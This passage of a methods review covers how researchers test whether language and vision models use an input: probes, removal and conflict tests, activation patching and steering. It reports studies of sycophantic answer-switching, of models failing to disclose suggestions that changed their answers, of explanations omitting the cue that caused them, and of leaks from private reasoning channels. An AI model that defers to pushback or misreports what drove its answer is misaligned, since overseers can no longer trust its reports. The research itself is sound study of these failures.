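In the experiments described so far, information was readable but had little or no effect. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found both this and the converse in one network. They trained a vision transformer to count black squares and rectangles in simple images, and it made no errors. This kind of model divides an image into patches and keeps a list of activations, called a token, for each patch. An extra token, called CLS, collects information for the final answer.

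The researchers made pairs of images, one with two objects and one with the second object removed. They then copied a token from one image's run into the other's and checked whether the count changed. Separately, they trained linear probes to read the total count from single tokens.

| Token | Layers | Could a probe read the count? | Did copying the token change the count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An object in both images | Middle | Weakly | Yes |
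| An object in both images | Final | Over 90% | No |
| CLS | Middle | About 90% | No |
| CLS | Final | Over 90% | Yes |

The first row is surprising because the object was the same in both images. Copying its token from the two-object image still changed the answer from 1 to 2, and copying in the other direction changed it from 2 to 1. The token evidently carried information about the rest of the image by the middle layers.

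Huang and Chang suggest that attention is still gathering information from the object tokens in the middle layers but has stopped by the final layer. The count in a final-layer object token would then be left over and unused. In the middle layers, CLS already contains a good estimate, but later layers may still add to it, which could undo the effect of a copied token. They call this account preliminary, and it rests on one trained model and 20 image pairs.

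A strong effect from a weakly readable token is consistent with the claim that use implies availability, because later layers can pick up information that a linear probe misses. The probe also had to identify an exact count from 1 to 10, whereas the copied token only had to shift the answer between neighbouring counts. With more objects, copying tokens often moved the answer towards the right total without reaching it. For example, copying the rectangle's token from a three-object image into an image of the rectangle alone raised the count from 1 to 2, but never to 3.

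### Recognising a cue without following it

The same gap appears in experiments that measure only a model's outputs. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) tested 13 language models on 500 short fictional scenarios they had built. In one test, two observers disagree about a fact, such as where something is. One observer's earlier reports were right 7 times out of 8, and the other's 4 out of 8. The researchers asked each model which observer had the better record. In a separate request that included nothing from the first, they asked it which account to support.

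They then swapped the two records and left everything else alone. If the second observer supports account B, the effect of the record is

Δ = P(B | second observer has the better record) − P(B | first observer has the better record).

A model that always follows the better record has an effect of 100 percentage points, and one that ignores the records has an effect of 0. These are the results for six models on the 300 most tightly matched worlds:

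| Model | Correctly named the better record | Effect of swapping the records |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 6.3 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 100.0% | 73.0 points |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100.0% | 88.3 points |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100.0% | 100.0 points |

All six models could almost always identify the better record, so differences in availability can't explain the differences in use. Occasional recognition errors can't explain them either. Zhang and colleagues repeated the analysis for Qwen3.5-27B, another model in the study, using only worlds where it had named the better record both times. The effect was 0.68 points, compared with 0.67 in the original analysis.

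The question about the records may have led a model to compare them when it had not done so in choosing an account. The test therefore shows only that the model could use the records when asked. An average effect near zero could also result from opposite effects in different worlds cancelling out.

A model may respond little to past records and still use other evidence. GPT-5.4 shifted by 70.2 points depending on whether two reports came from separate observations or from the same one. The same distinction shifted GPT-6 Sol by 0.7 points in that test, but by 42.3 points in another test that arranged the reports differently. A finding that a model uses or doesn't use an input applies to the arrangement in which researchers measured it.

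A model's use of evidence can also change when the evidence stays the same. For Qwen3.5-27B, restating the relevant facts at the end of the prompt raised the effect of swapping records from 1.0 to 25.6 points. Arranging the same facts by source gave an effect 25.0 points higher than irrelevant text of matched length did, so length alone was not responsible. Adding a general rule for weighing evidence as well raised the effect to 64.4 points. For the smaller Qwen3.5-9B, the effect did not exceed 0.6 points in any version, although the rule made the model more sensitive to whether reports had separate origins.

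The scenarios are artificial and the disputed cases have no correct answer, so a larger effect does not by itself mean better judgement. When the researchers added a trusted record that settled the dispute, all six models in the table were right at least 96 per cent of the time.

### Harding's three criteria

Philosophers discuss the same gap when they ask what it takes for a state inside a system to represent something. Harding (2023) proposed three criteria for language models. As Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, sets them out, a pattern of activations represents a property if it meets all of these:

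- **Information:** the pattern carries information about the property.
- **Use:** the system uses that information to perform a task.
- **Misrepresentation:** the pattern could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property for some input.

The first two correspond closely to availability and use, applied to an internal state. A state that meets only the first may be a by-product. *Use and usability* (2026), a paper on concepts of representation across several sciences, similarly argues that information in one brain area may be easy to decode, but plays no role in behaviour if it never reaches other parts of the system. The same seems to be true of the final-layer object tokens in the counting model.

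The third criterion is disputed. Suppose that in the chemistry example some activations normally track the letter the user suggested. On one occasion the user suggests B, but these activations take the pattern for C, and the chatbot leans towards C. Harding would say the activations misrepresented the suggestion. She includes the criterion because she thinks representation should explain success and misrepresentation should explain failure.

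Yetman objects that neither accurate representation nor misrepresentation alone explains success or failure, because the result also depends on how the system uses the representation. Someone who holds an accurate map of Toronto the wrong way round will reliably get lost, while someone whose map shows only the highways correctly will do fine if they stay on the highways. He therefore leaves misrepresentation out of his conditions. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), which covers when a model's internal states count as beliefs, also calls the misrepresentation criterion redundant for its purposes.

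By contrast, *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes a network that compares inputs and wrongly treats two of them as the same. We would naturally say that the network misrepresents them and that this helps explain its wrong output. Yetman's maps don't refute this, since an explanation can include both the error and how the system used it.

The third criterion is not needed to show that an input was used, however. If changing only the input changes the response, the input was used, whether or not any internal state could have misrepresented it. The criterion is more useful for explaining mistakes. In the chemistry example, a researcher could look for prompts where the internal pattern does not match the user's suggestion, and check which one the answer follows.

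Yetman also objects to tying representation to a particular task. He wants it to explain behaviour as broadly as a map of Toronto explains how someone can get between any two parts of the city. That may be right for a general theory, but the experiments support narrower claims, because BERT's dependence on phrase boundaries changed when the researchers hid the word, and Qwen3.5-27B's dependence on past records changed with the prompt.

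### What readability is still good for

Researchers can use probe results to choose where to intervene. Darade and Thorat tested the route from the D position because their probes had found the intermediate values there. Elazar and colleagues needed their classifiers to find which directions to delete. Goldstein and Levinstein describe the same approach with Othello-GPT, a model trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Probes read the contents of each square with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. A researcher can find which activations a probe relies on, edit them so that a black square reads as white, and check whether the model's next move fits the edited board.

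But the place where a probe is most accurate may not be the best place to intervene. In the counting model, probes on the object tokens were most accurate at the final layer, where copying those tokens had no effect. Copying them in the middle layers changed the answer.

Readability can also limit how much an input could have affected a response. Suppose we toss a coin to decide whether a prompt includes the remark "I think it's B", and keep the chemistry question the same. Let R be everything the rest of the model receives after some layer, and let a be the best accuracy any classifier can achieve when using R to guess whether the remark was present.

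One such classifier runs the rest of the model and guesses "present" whenever the answer is B. With p(1) and p(0) as the probabilities of answering B with and without the remark, and d as the difference between them, this classifier is right with probability

½p(1) + ½(1 − p(0)) = ½ + ½d.

The best classifier must do at least as well, so d ≤ 2a − 1. If the remark makes B less likely, reversing the guesses gives the same limit on the size of the decrease. If the best classifier is right 55 per cent of the time, the remark can shift the probability of B by at most 10 percentage points.

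Researchers rarely know a. A trained probe shows only that a is at least as high as the probe's accuracy. Elazar and colleagues write that when a probe does no better than chance, the model cannot use the information. This follows only if the probe can extract whatever the rest of the model can and no other route carries the information past the place being probed. Ravichander and colleagues say more cautiously that a negative result can be more meaningful than a positive one.

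The case for a limit is strongest near the end of a model, where little computation remains. In the main BERT test, the remaining step scored each possible word with a weighted sum of the activations, as a linear probe does. In the middle of the counting model, several layers remained, and they responded to differences that the linear probe mostly missed.

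## How does changing the input show that a response depends on it?

An experimenter can change an input in three ways to test whether a response depends on it. In the chemistry example, they are:

- **Removal:** delete the remark "I think it's B" and keep the rest of the prompt.
- **Substitution:** replace the remark with one of the same kind but different content, such as "I think it's C."
- **Conflict:** supply two sources that point to different answers, such as a user who suggests B and a textbook passage that supports C.

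Removing a remark from the input tests whether the answer depends on its presence, and replacing it with a different remark tests whether the answer depends on what it says. Making two sources conflict shows which one the system follows, but the system may treat either source differently when it appears alone.

The effect on each item, d_i, is a difference between two probabilities, so the experimenter has to run each version several times to estimate it. Let r_i(1) and r_i(0) be the shares of runs on item i that give the response with and without the input. Over N items, the estimated average effect is

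D = (1/N) × the sum over all items of [r_i(1) − r_i(0)].

Every item appears in both conditions, so the comparison is paired. This prevents a difference in difficulty between two sets of questions from being mistaken for an effect of the input.

### The rate without the input

Suppose the chatbot answers B in 90 of 100 runs with the remark. If it answers B in 88 of 100 runs without the remark, the remark's effect is 2 percentage points. If it answers B in only 20 of 100 runs without it, the effect is 70 points. The result with the remark is the same in both cases, so it cannot show on its own whether the remark mattered.

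Counting changed answers doesn't fully show whether a response depends on the input, because answers can also change between two runs of the same prompt. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports how often hints led 12 models to switch to the hinted option, with averages from 20.2 per cent for MiniMax-M2.5 to 44.6 per cent for Qwen3.5-27B. If a model picks the hinted option with probability p whether or not the hint is there, one run without the hint and one with it will show a switch to that option with probability p(1 − p). At p = 0.5, a hint with no effect would be followed by a switch 25 per cent of the time. Models answer many questions the same way every time, so chance probably accounts for much less in practice. Still, an experimenter needs a second run without the hint to know how much to subtract.

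Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, used this subtraction in their tests of eleven models. Each test replayed a question, an answer already given, a line from the user and a request to answer again. The control omitted only the user's line. In one part of the study, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 26 per cent of its answers in the control, even though no user had objected.

The size of the effect depended heavily on what the user said. When the user stated the opposite opinion fairly confidently, GPT-5 mini's rate of change rose by 38.1 points over the control. When the user mildly questioned the answer without proposing another, it rose by 4.7 points. For Claude Haiku 4.5, mild questioning had the larger effect, with a rise of 21.7 points compared with 13.1 for the opposite opinion. A model that hardly responds to one kind of pushback may therefore respond strongly to another.

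As with the chemistry remark, deleting the user's line removes more than its content. In some tests, Huang and Zhang replayed an answer that the model seldom gives by itself. Adding the confident opposing line then raised the rate at which models changed their answer by 32.5 to 76.8 points in nine of ten models. Much of this change was a return to the model's usual answer, because the models dropped the replayed answers almost regardless of what the line said. Detecting this requires comparing lines with different content, since comparing one line with no line would suggest strong deference to the user.

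An input can also have an effect without changing the answer. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) measures how far a model's original answer leads the suggested one, and how far the suggestion pushes the model towards the suggested answer. The answer can switch to the suggested one only if the push is at least as large as the lead. If C leads B by 3 units and the remark pushes the chatbot 2 units towards B, it will still prefer C. An experimenter who sees only the preferred answer will miss this effect, which is visible in the model's probabilities.

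### A rule for labelling single answers

An average effect doesn't show whether a suggestion made the difference to one particular answer. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, wanted a label for each answer and used the following rule:

1. Ask the question with the suggestion and record the answer.
2. Ask the same question four times without the suggestion, and count how many of the four answers match it.
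3. If the recorded answer matches the suggestion and at most one of the four does, call the suggestion *influential*.
4. If the recorded answer does not match the suggestion, or at least three of the four do, call it *non-influential*.
5. If the recorded answer matches and exactly two of the four do, leave the case unscored.

Four answers are a small sample, and we can calculate how often they mislead. Suppose the suggestion has no effect, and the model gives the suggested answer with probability p either way. Among the cases where the recorded answer matches the suggestion, the share wrongly labelled influential is the probability of zero or one match in four:

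(1 − p)⁴ + 4p(1 − p)³.

If the model gives the suggested answer half the time anyway, this is 1/16 + 4/16 = 5/16, or about 31 per cent.

| Rate of the suggested answer without the suggestion | Labelled influential | Unscored | Labelled non-influential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 94.8% | 4.9% | 0.4% |
| 25% | 73.8% | 21.1% | 5.1% |
| 50% | 31.3% | 37.5% | 31.3% |
| 75% | 5.1% | 21.1% | 73.8% |
| 90% | 0.4% | 4.9% | 94.8% |

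The high rate in the first row applies to few runs, because a model that gives the suggested answer 10 per cent of the time will rarely produce a case to label. False "influential" labels peak at just under 20 per cent of all runs, when the model gives the suggested answer about a third of the time.

The same table applies if the suggestion does have an effect. Suppose it raises the rate of B from 50 to 100 per cent on some question. The runs with the suggestion then all have identical conditions and all give B, yet 31 per cent of them will count as influenced and another 31 per cent as not influenced.

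More runs or a stricter limit reduces the error. With eight answers instead of four, and a limit of two matches instead of one, the chance of a false label at p = 0.5 falls to 37/256, or 14 per cent. Requiring no matches in four answers lowers it to 1/16, or 6 per cent. When Zhou and colleagues accepted only cases where none or all of the answers matched, their main conclusions did not change.

They also checked the labels against a direct estimate of the effect, using eight answers with the suggestion and eight without. In an untrained model, the suggestion raised the rate of the suggested answer by an average of 82 percentage points in the cases labelled influential. The rise was at least 50 points in more than 90 per cent of these cases, so few of the labels seem to be due to chance. The check used a small set of trivia questions and a model that often follows suggestions. Where real influence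 is rarer, the same number of false labels makes up a larger share of the cases labelled influential.

The label "non-influential" includes some suggestions that affected the response. If a suggestion raises the rate of B from 75 to 100 per cent, the model has used it in the sense that it changed the response's probability, but the rule will usually label it non-influential. The label also applies whenever the model gives an answer other than the suggested one, even if the suggestion caused that answer by prompting the model to correct the user.

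A simpler rule counts a suggestion as influential whenever the answer matches it. Zhou and colleagues tested this rule on models they had trained, using balanced accuracy, the average of the rates of correct labels on influential and non-influential cases. Guessing scores 0.50. The rule scored between 0.94 and 0.99 for wrong suggestions, but only 0.53 to 0.58 for correct ones with two models from the Qwen family. A match with a wrong suggestion was good evidence of influence because these models seldom gave the wrong answers without it, but a match with a correct suggestion was little evidence because they often knew the answer already. Researchers who suggest only wrong answers are relying on the model rarely giving those answers without the suggestion, even if they never measure how often it does.

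### Asking the system

Asking the system what it relied on would take much less work. Zhou and colleagues tried this with eleven frontier models on 1,708 questions about trivia and common misconceptions. Each question appeared once with a correct suggestion and once with a wrong one, in the form "I think the answer is X, but I'm really not sure." They told the model to finish by naming any supplied information its answer depended on, or to write "none". They used the four runs without the suggestion to determine whether it had influenced the answer.

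| Model | Named the suggestion when it was influential | Named it when it was not | Influential cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 65% | 282 |
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 23% | 270 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 31% | 7% | 396 |
| GPT-5 nano | 20% | 9% | 298 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19% | 5% | 266 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 17% | 4% | 207 |
| GPT-5 | 16% | 3% | 237 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 11% | 3% | 191 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10% | 2% | 126 |
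| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% | 1% | 225 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1% | 0% | 184 |

Nine of the eleven models usually failed to mention a suggestion that had changed their answer. GPT-5 mini mentioned most of the suggestions that had changed its answer, but mentioned those that had made no difference almost as often. GPT-5.5 did best, with a balanced accuracy of 0.66, but its reports are still weak evidence. Suggestions influenced about 8 per cent of its answers overall. They had influenced roughly 17 or 18 per cent of the answers where it mentioned them and about 5 per cent of those where it did not.

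At least 98.9 per cent of each model's responses contained a readable final line, so formatting errors do not explain the failure to disclose influential suggestions. Zhou and colleagues also had a judge model read the rest of the response in a sample of cases where the final line named nothing. Among the cases where the suggestion had influenced the answer, it found a disclosure in 0 to 3 per cent. The phrase "depends on" could also be too vague, since a model might reasonably cite a suggestion that it checked and agreed with. In a separate test on three smaller models, the researchers asked for only the information without which the answer would have been different. Qwen3-8B then named about one in five influential suggestions. Qwen3-14B named most of them, but also 44 to 46 per cent of those that had made no difference.

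Training can improve the reports. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned small models on their own answers, after correcting the final line to match the results of the repeated runs. Qwen3-8B's balanced accuracy rose from 0.49 to 0.86 on the main test. When they instead trained it to acknowledge influence in its reasoning, its reasoning scored 0.74, but its final line stayed at 0.50.

A model can accurately report what influenced its answer without having access to the process that produced it. A classifier given only the question and the suggested answer predicted influence fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.78 among answers that adopted the suggestion. Adding the trained model's own statement raised this to 0.87. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports a similar result for models trained to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their answers. Training made them better at predicting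 whether removing a hint would change their answer, but they only approached or matched Claude Opus 4.8, a different model that read the same transcript. Both studies determined the correct labels by comparing runs with and without the input, so the evidence that self-reports can be accurate also depends on a removal test.

The rule requires running the model again to get four extra answers for each piece of information. If the pieces matter only in combination, the experimenter has to remove combinations as well. Some inputs, such as a tool's output in the middle of a long task, are also hard to remove without changing the task.

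### Effects on a text that already exists

When the response is a long passage of reasoning that would come out differently on every run, an experimenter can keep one passage fixed and measure the probability the model assigns to it under each version of the input. Lorup (2026), in *Counterfactual Likelihood Tests for Indirect Influence in Private Reasoning Channels*, did this with a model that plays two roles. A proposer, A, reasons privately and then makes a public statement. A verifier, B, reads the statement, reasons privately and replies. Lorup tested whether A's private reasoning affected what B wrote.

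He compared two versions of the model. In the masked version, B could not attend directly to A's private text, and in the unmasked version it could. He then tried several measures:

| Measure | Unmasked | Masked |
|---|---|---|
| Four-word sequences shared by A's private text and B's text | – | 84% |
| The same, leaving out sequences from the prompt and public statements | 64% | 54% |
| Random strings or absurd claims planted in private text that the other role repeated | 0% | 0% |
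| Counterfactual likelihood | 54.4% | 13.6% |

Judged by word overlap alone, private text appeared to leak heavily even with the mask in place, because both roles were solving the same problem and arrived at the same equations and facts independently. The planted strings showed no leak even without the mask, because B could read them but had no reason to repeat nonsense. Only the likelihood test clearly separated the masked and unmasked versions.

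The likelihood test replaces A's private reasoning, X, with private reasoning from an unrelated example, called the donor, X′. The public statement P and B's text T stay the same. Let ℓ be the average negative log-probability that the model assigns to each token of T, so that a higher value means a less expected text. Then

Δ = ℓ(T after X′ and P) − ℓ(T after X and P).

If Δ is positive, B's text was more probable after A's real reasoning than after the donor's. Lorup reports the share of comparisons with a positive Δ as the influence rate.

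Lorup's first version of this test did not control for the donor's length. The model encodes the position of each token, so a donor of a different length shifts everything that follows. If the donor is 40 tokens longer, B's text lies 40 positions further from the question. This can change the text's probability even when B has no access to the content of the private reasoning. In terms of Woodward's conditions, the swap could affect the response by a route other than the input under test. Lorup fixed this by using donors with exactly as many tokens as the original.

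With matched lengths, the rate in the reverse direction, from B's private reasoning to A's later text, fell from 5.1 to 2.0 per cent. The rate from A to B, which had prompted the suspicion, rose from 22.2 to 25.3 per cent. Length was therefore a confound, but it doesn't explain A's effect on B. Lorup's explanation is that the model computes its activations for A's public statement after reading A's private reasoning, so they can carry traces of that reasoning to B even when the statement's words are the same. When he blocked this route as well, Δ was exactly zero in all 13,734 comparisons. He notes that this result follows partly from the design, because the block leaves the swapped text no path to B.

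Lorup does not report what the influence rate would be if the private reasoning had no real effect. If no path exists, Δ is zero and so is the rate. If a path exists but irrelevant differences between texts push Δ up or down at random, about half the values will be positive. In that case, the unmasked model's 54.4 per cent would be barely above chance.

The low rates suggest that the early figures may not count every positive Δ. From B to A, the rate was 2.0 per cent and the average Δ was 0.011. If only 2 per cent of the values were above zero, they would have to average at least 0.55, far above the overall averages of 0.01 to 0.07. A cutoff above zero would better explain these numbers. Lorup states a cutoff of 0.05 for his later, larger experiments, but that does not give a chance level either, because the share of random values above 0.05 depends on how widely they vary.

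The comparison between directions is stronger. Across three versions of the model, 23.6 to 39.3 per cent of Δ values from A to B exceeded 0.05, compared with 2.3 to 7.0 per cent from B to A. The rate was higher from A to B in all 15 combinations of model version and random seed. This is good evidence that A's reasoning affects B's text more than B's reasoning affects A's text, although the two directions are not perfectly matched. In 82 to 95 per cent of the comparisons from B to A, the conversation had ended and Lorup had to generate a continuation for A. He could estimate a chance level by replacing one unrelated donor with another and counting how often the difference exceeds 0.05.

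### When the same information is available elsewhere

Removing an input may change nothing because the system can get the same information from another source. Suppose a user's remark and a textbook passage both support answer B. The chatbot answers B in 90 per cent of runs when either or both are present, and in 20 per cent when both are absent. Deleting only one of them has no effect, so both seem unused when tested separately, but deleting them together lowers the rate by 70 percentage points.

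Tang, Du and colleagues (2026) created this situation deliberately in *Out of Sight, Into Memory*. They used satellite and aerial images too large for a model to take in at full detail. The model saw a reduced overview of the whole scene, plus a "memory" of 64 tokens that summarised a close-up of one region. It then answered questions about that region, such as what small objects were there. The memory was the only source of close-up detail in one condition, while in the other the model also saw the close-up itself. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy Qwen2.5-VL lost under each change to the memory, with 95 per cent intervals.

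| Change to the memory | Memory is the only source of detail | Close-up also present |
|---|---|---|
| Removed | 3.5 (2.6 to 4.4) | 0.2 (−0.5 to 0.9) |
| Replaced with zeros | 4.5 (3.6 to 5.3) | 1.2 (0.5 to 1.9) |
| Replaced with the memory of another region | 6.0 (4.9 to 7.1) | 3.7 (2.8 to 4.7) |

With the close-up present, putting in the memory of another region lowered the score by 3.7 points, so the model's answers still depended on what the memory contained. By the standard that some intervention on the input changes the response, the model was using the memory, even though removing it made almost no difference.

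Substituting a memory of the wrong region both removes correct information and supplies misleading information, so it does not show that the correct memory was helping. When the model had the close-up, the correct memory contributed almost nothing to its accuracy, so nearly all of the 3.7-point drop must come from the misleading information. On a second set of images, with a newer model and the close-up present, removing the memory raised accuracy by 7.2 points and substituting another region's memory lowered it by 16.1, so the model was using the memory even though it would have done better without it.

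Redundancy also occurs in ordinary documents. Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, describe a report on an election in which 92 per cent of voters saw more mudslinging than in past elections. The figure appears in both a chart and the text on page 7, and again in both on page 34. In a sample of questions about long documents, 19.5 per cent involved a fact that also appeared outside the place annotators had marked as its source.

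For questions about repeated facts, Yuan and colleagues first hid the marked place, then every copy of the fact they knew of. Qwen2.5-VL-7B had answered 29 of these questions correctly. It still got 86.2 per cent of them right with the marked place hidden, but only 31.0 per cent with all known copies hidden. For GPT-6.1 Sol, on 32 questions, the figures were 93.8 and 53.1 per cent. Some answers were still correct with all known copies hidden, perhaps because the model knew or guessed the answer, or because the annotators had missed a copy.

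The researchers separate three questions that such tests can confuse. Hiding one copy of a fact tests whether the answer needs that copy, while hiding every copy tests whether the answer depends on the fact at all. Neither test shows which copy the model used, because hiding the chart, the sentence or both gives the same results whichever one it used. An experimenter could print a different figure in each place and see which one appears in the answer, but this creates a disagreement that wasn't in the original document, and the model might read the altered document differently because of it.

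Methods for tracing an answer to its sources often rely on removing one passage at a time. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) gives the usual score for a passage c in a context C, with a question X and an answer Y:

s = log P(Y | C and X) − log P(Y | C without c, and X).

A score near zero could mean that the model did not use the passage, or that it had the same information from another passage or from training. *Cited but Unused* (2026) tested whether such scores could separate claims based on the supplied sources from claims based on the model's memory. Across six models, removing one passage gave an AUROC of 0.541 to 0.667, where guessing gives 0.5. Removing the whole context did somewhat better, at 0.619 to 0.751, but a model can still produce a remembered fact without any context. A more elaborate method, which removes many random combinations of sources,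 had an AUROC of 0.507 on the one model tested.

### Setting two sources against each other

When two possible sources of a response normally agree, a conflict design can help show which one the response depends on. If a model correctly classifies a published clinical trial as a success, its answer may come from the abstract or from its training data. The experimenter can edit the abstract to report the opposite result. An answer based on the abstract should then change, while one based on the training data should not.

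In *Evidence Use and Identifier-Conditioned Prior Knowledge in Large Language Model Classification*, Windisch, Koechli and colleagues (2026) asked three models whether each of 250 cancer trials had met its main goal. They first removed information in steps until only the trial's DOI was left, a code that identifies a paper but doesn't state its result. They then reversed the outcome reported in the abstract with as few edits as possible. Finally, they put the real DOI back beside the false abstract, to give the model a cue to the true result. The table shows accuracy. In the last two rows, an answer counts as correct if it agrees with the edited abstract.

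| Input | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title and abstract | 96% | 96% | 97% |
| Title only | 82% | 88% | 79% |
| DOI only | 67% | 63% | 63% |
| Title and abstract, with the outcome reversed | 99% | 98% | 96% |
| The same, with the real DOI | 99% | 97% | 95% |

High accuracy on the original abstracts could have come from either source. When the outcomes were reversed, the models nearly always followed the abstract they were given, which settles the question for this task. A removal test alone would have been harder to interpret. Accuracy stayed well above chance without the abstract, partly because some titles give clues to the result.

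The evidence that the DOI matters is much weaker. A model that always answered "positive" would score 58.4 per cent, because that share of the 250 trials were successes. With the DOI alone, the 95 per cent intervals were 61 to 73 for GPT-5.2 and 57 to 69 for the other two models, so only GPT-5.2's interval excludes that baseline. Even a clear lead would not prove that a model remembered the trials, because a DOI can reveal the publisher, journal and year, and some journals may publish more successful trials than others. Windisch and colleagues say that swapping DOIs between trials, or inventing DOIs with the same publisher and year, would help to separate memory from these other cues.

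In the conflict itself, adding the real DOI lowered accuracy by about one point (two or three trials out of 250) for Gemini and Claude and left GPT-5.2 unchanged. The models ran with some randomness, so running the same prompts twice might produce a difference of that size. The researchers read the drop as a sign that identifiers occasionally compete with the text, but they would need repeated runs of both conditions to show it.

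The edited abstracts may also have made the conflict easier to resolve than a natural one. Two of the three models scored higher on the false abstracts than on the real ones, possibly because the edited sentences stated the outcome more plainly. An explicit statement in the text overrode whatever the models had memorised, but a vague or incomplete abstract might not.

Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) found in *Faithfulness vs. Safety* that evidence in the prompt could override even very basic knowledge. They took 203 questions comparing medical treatments, each accompanied by reports of real trials, and replaced the treatment's name in both the questions and the reports. The replacement was a made-up word, an unrelated medical treatment, an everyday object such as a bowling ball, or a toxic or illicit substance such as mustard gas or heroin. Nine models chose whether the outcome was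 higher, lower, no different or uncertain. The models also answered the questions without the reports, which provided a baseline for the effect of the name.

Without the reports, the new names made the models more likely to answer "uncertain", so the models could sometimes recognise that the treatment was implausible. With the reports, the models gave largely the same answers as for the real treatment. Even when the prompt encouraged scepticism, the new names raised the average rate of "uncertain" by less than 13 points for every model. The effect of the name therefore depended on what else was in the prompt, and an experimenter who tested it only with the reports might have concluded that the models knew nothing about the substances. The questions asked what "these studies" showed, so some of the models may have been reporting the studies' findings without accepting that the treatment would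 work.

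## What do interventions inside the system add, and what can mislead?

Changing a prompt can show that a response depends on an input, but not which parts of the model carry the information. To find that out, researchers change the activations while the model is running. Such a change can alter the response for reasons unrelated to the information being tested, so it needs its own controls.

### Ablation, patching and steering

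*Ablation* removes a component to test whether the response needs it. In the chemistry example, a researcher could run the model on the prompt containing "I think it's B", set the output of one attention head to zero, and let the rest of the model finish. (A model divides each attention step among several heads.) If B becomes less likely, the head was contributing to that answer. A head may never output zeros in normal use, so researchers often substitute its average output over many prompts, or its output on some unrelated prompt. They can also erase a single direction v, of length 1, from the activations h:

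h − (h·v)v.

This leaves everything at right angles to v unchanged.

*Activation patching* tests whether a component carries the content that differs between two prompts:

1. Run the model on the prompt with "I think it's B" and save the component's activations.
2. Run it on the same prompt with "I think it's C", but put the saved activations in place of the component's own.
3. Compare the answer with that of an ordinary run on the "C" prompt. If B becomes more likely, the component carried something that differed between the two remarks.

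Patching can also be limited to one direction. The activations h then keep everything except their position along v, which comes from the donor run:

h + (h_donor·v − h·v)v.

If h is (3, 1), the donor is (1, 4) and v is (0, 1), the patched activations are (3, 4).

*Steering* tests whether pushing a model's activations in some direction is enough to change its response. A researcher might take the average activations over many prompts suggesting B, subtract the average over prompts suggesting C, and add a multiple of the difference to the activations while the model answers a new question. If B becomes more likely, the direction gives some control over the answer. Joshi and colleagues point out that this doesn't show that the model normally uses that direction. The direction may mix several concepts, and other directions may have the same effect.

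### Subtracting what any change would do

A large enough disturbance almost anywhere in a model will change its output. To show that the content of an edit mattered, researchers compare it with a matched control. The difference is the edit's *specificity*:

specificity = effect of the real intervention − effect of the matched control.

In *CausalGym*, Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024) extended to interventions what Hewitt and Liang did for probes with random labels. They compared seven ways of finding a direction to patch, using 29 grammatical tasks. A typical task starts with "The author near the senators", which calls for "is", and patches in activations from "The authors near the senators", which calls for "are". They measured how far the patch shifted the log odds between the two words.

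The most effective method was distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction until patching along it produces the desired word. On the largest model Arora and colleagues tested, DAS shifted the log odds by an average of 9.95, compared with 3.42 for a direction taken from a linear probe. In the control task, they replaced the two correct words with "dog" and "give", which are unrelated to the grammar. After they subtracted the control effect, DAS scored 2.48 and the probe 3.79. Most of the apparent advantage of DAS came from its ability to make a model produce whatever words the direction was trained to produce. DAS even found effective directions in an untrained model.

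### Does an explanation draw on what caused the answer?

When a chatbot is asked why it gave an answer, it produces the explanation in a further computation. That computation might use whatever caused the answer, or it might invent a plausible story from the answer alone. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) looked for evidence inside four small models. The models answered 2,116 multiple-choice questions with and without the cue "A domain expert reviewing this question concluded that the answer is (X)", where X was always wrong.

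| Model | Rise in the rate of answering X | Explanations that mentioned the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 68.3 points | 1.75% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 63.8 points | 0.43% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.0 points | 6.43% |
| Llama-3.2-1B (added later) | 29.7 points | 1.37% |

The cue strongly affected the answers, but the explanations almost never mentioned it. This omission doesn't show whether the cue affected the explanations, because a model could use the cue without naming it.

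For the internal tests, Eftekharizadeh fixed the answer at X and ended the prompt with "Why did you choose (X)? Because". The comparison prompt was the same except that the expert named a different wrong option, X′. The main measurement was the probability of each possible first word of the explanation. Let p be these probabilities normally, p* after an intervention and p′ when the prompt itself names X′, and let u = log p′ − log p. Then the effect of the intervention is

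Δ = [(p* − p)·u] / [(p′ − p)·u].

An effect of 1 means the intervention moved the probabilities as far towards the X′ version as rewriting the cue did, and 0 means no movement in that direction.

Eftekharizadeh examined three kinds of evidence, each with its own control.

**Attribution** ranks components by how much of the cue's effect each one carries. In earlier work with another form of cue, the top 24 of 476 components carried 91 per cent of the effect on the answer, 2.85 times as much as random components of the same types in the same layers. For the effect on the explanation, the ratio was 2.42 in one set of items. In a separate set it was 1.85, below the threshold of 2.0 fixed in advance, and the effect was also too small relative to its spread. Some components matter for producing almost any text, so a short list of important components does not show that they carry the cue.

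In the transport intervention, the researcher patches activations from the answering stage into the explaining stage. This produced an effect of 0.194, about a fifth of the effect of rewriting the cue. But patching in activations from a run in which the expert named X′ produced nearly the same effect, 0.189. The average of the two, 0.1915, is the generic effect, and half their difference, only −0.0025, is the cue-specific effect. The patch had copied activations from the cue's words onto positions belonging to other words, which disrupted the computation whichever option the cue named.

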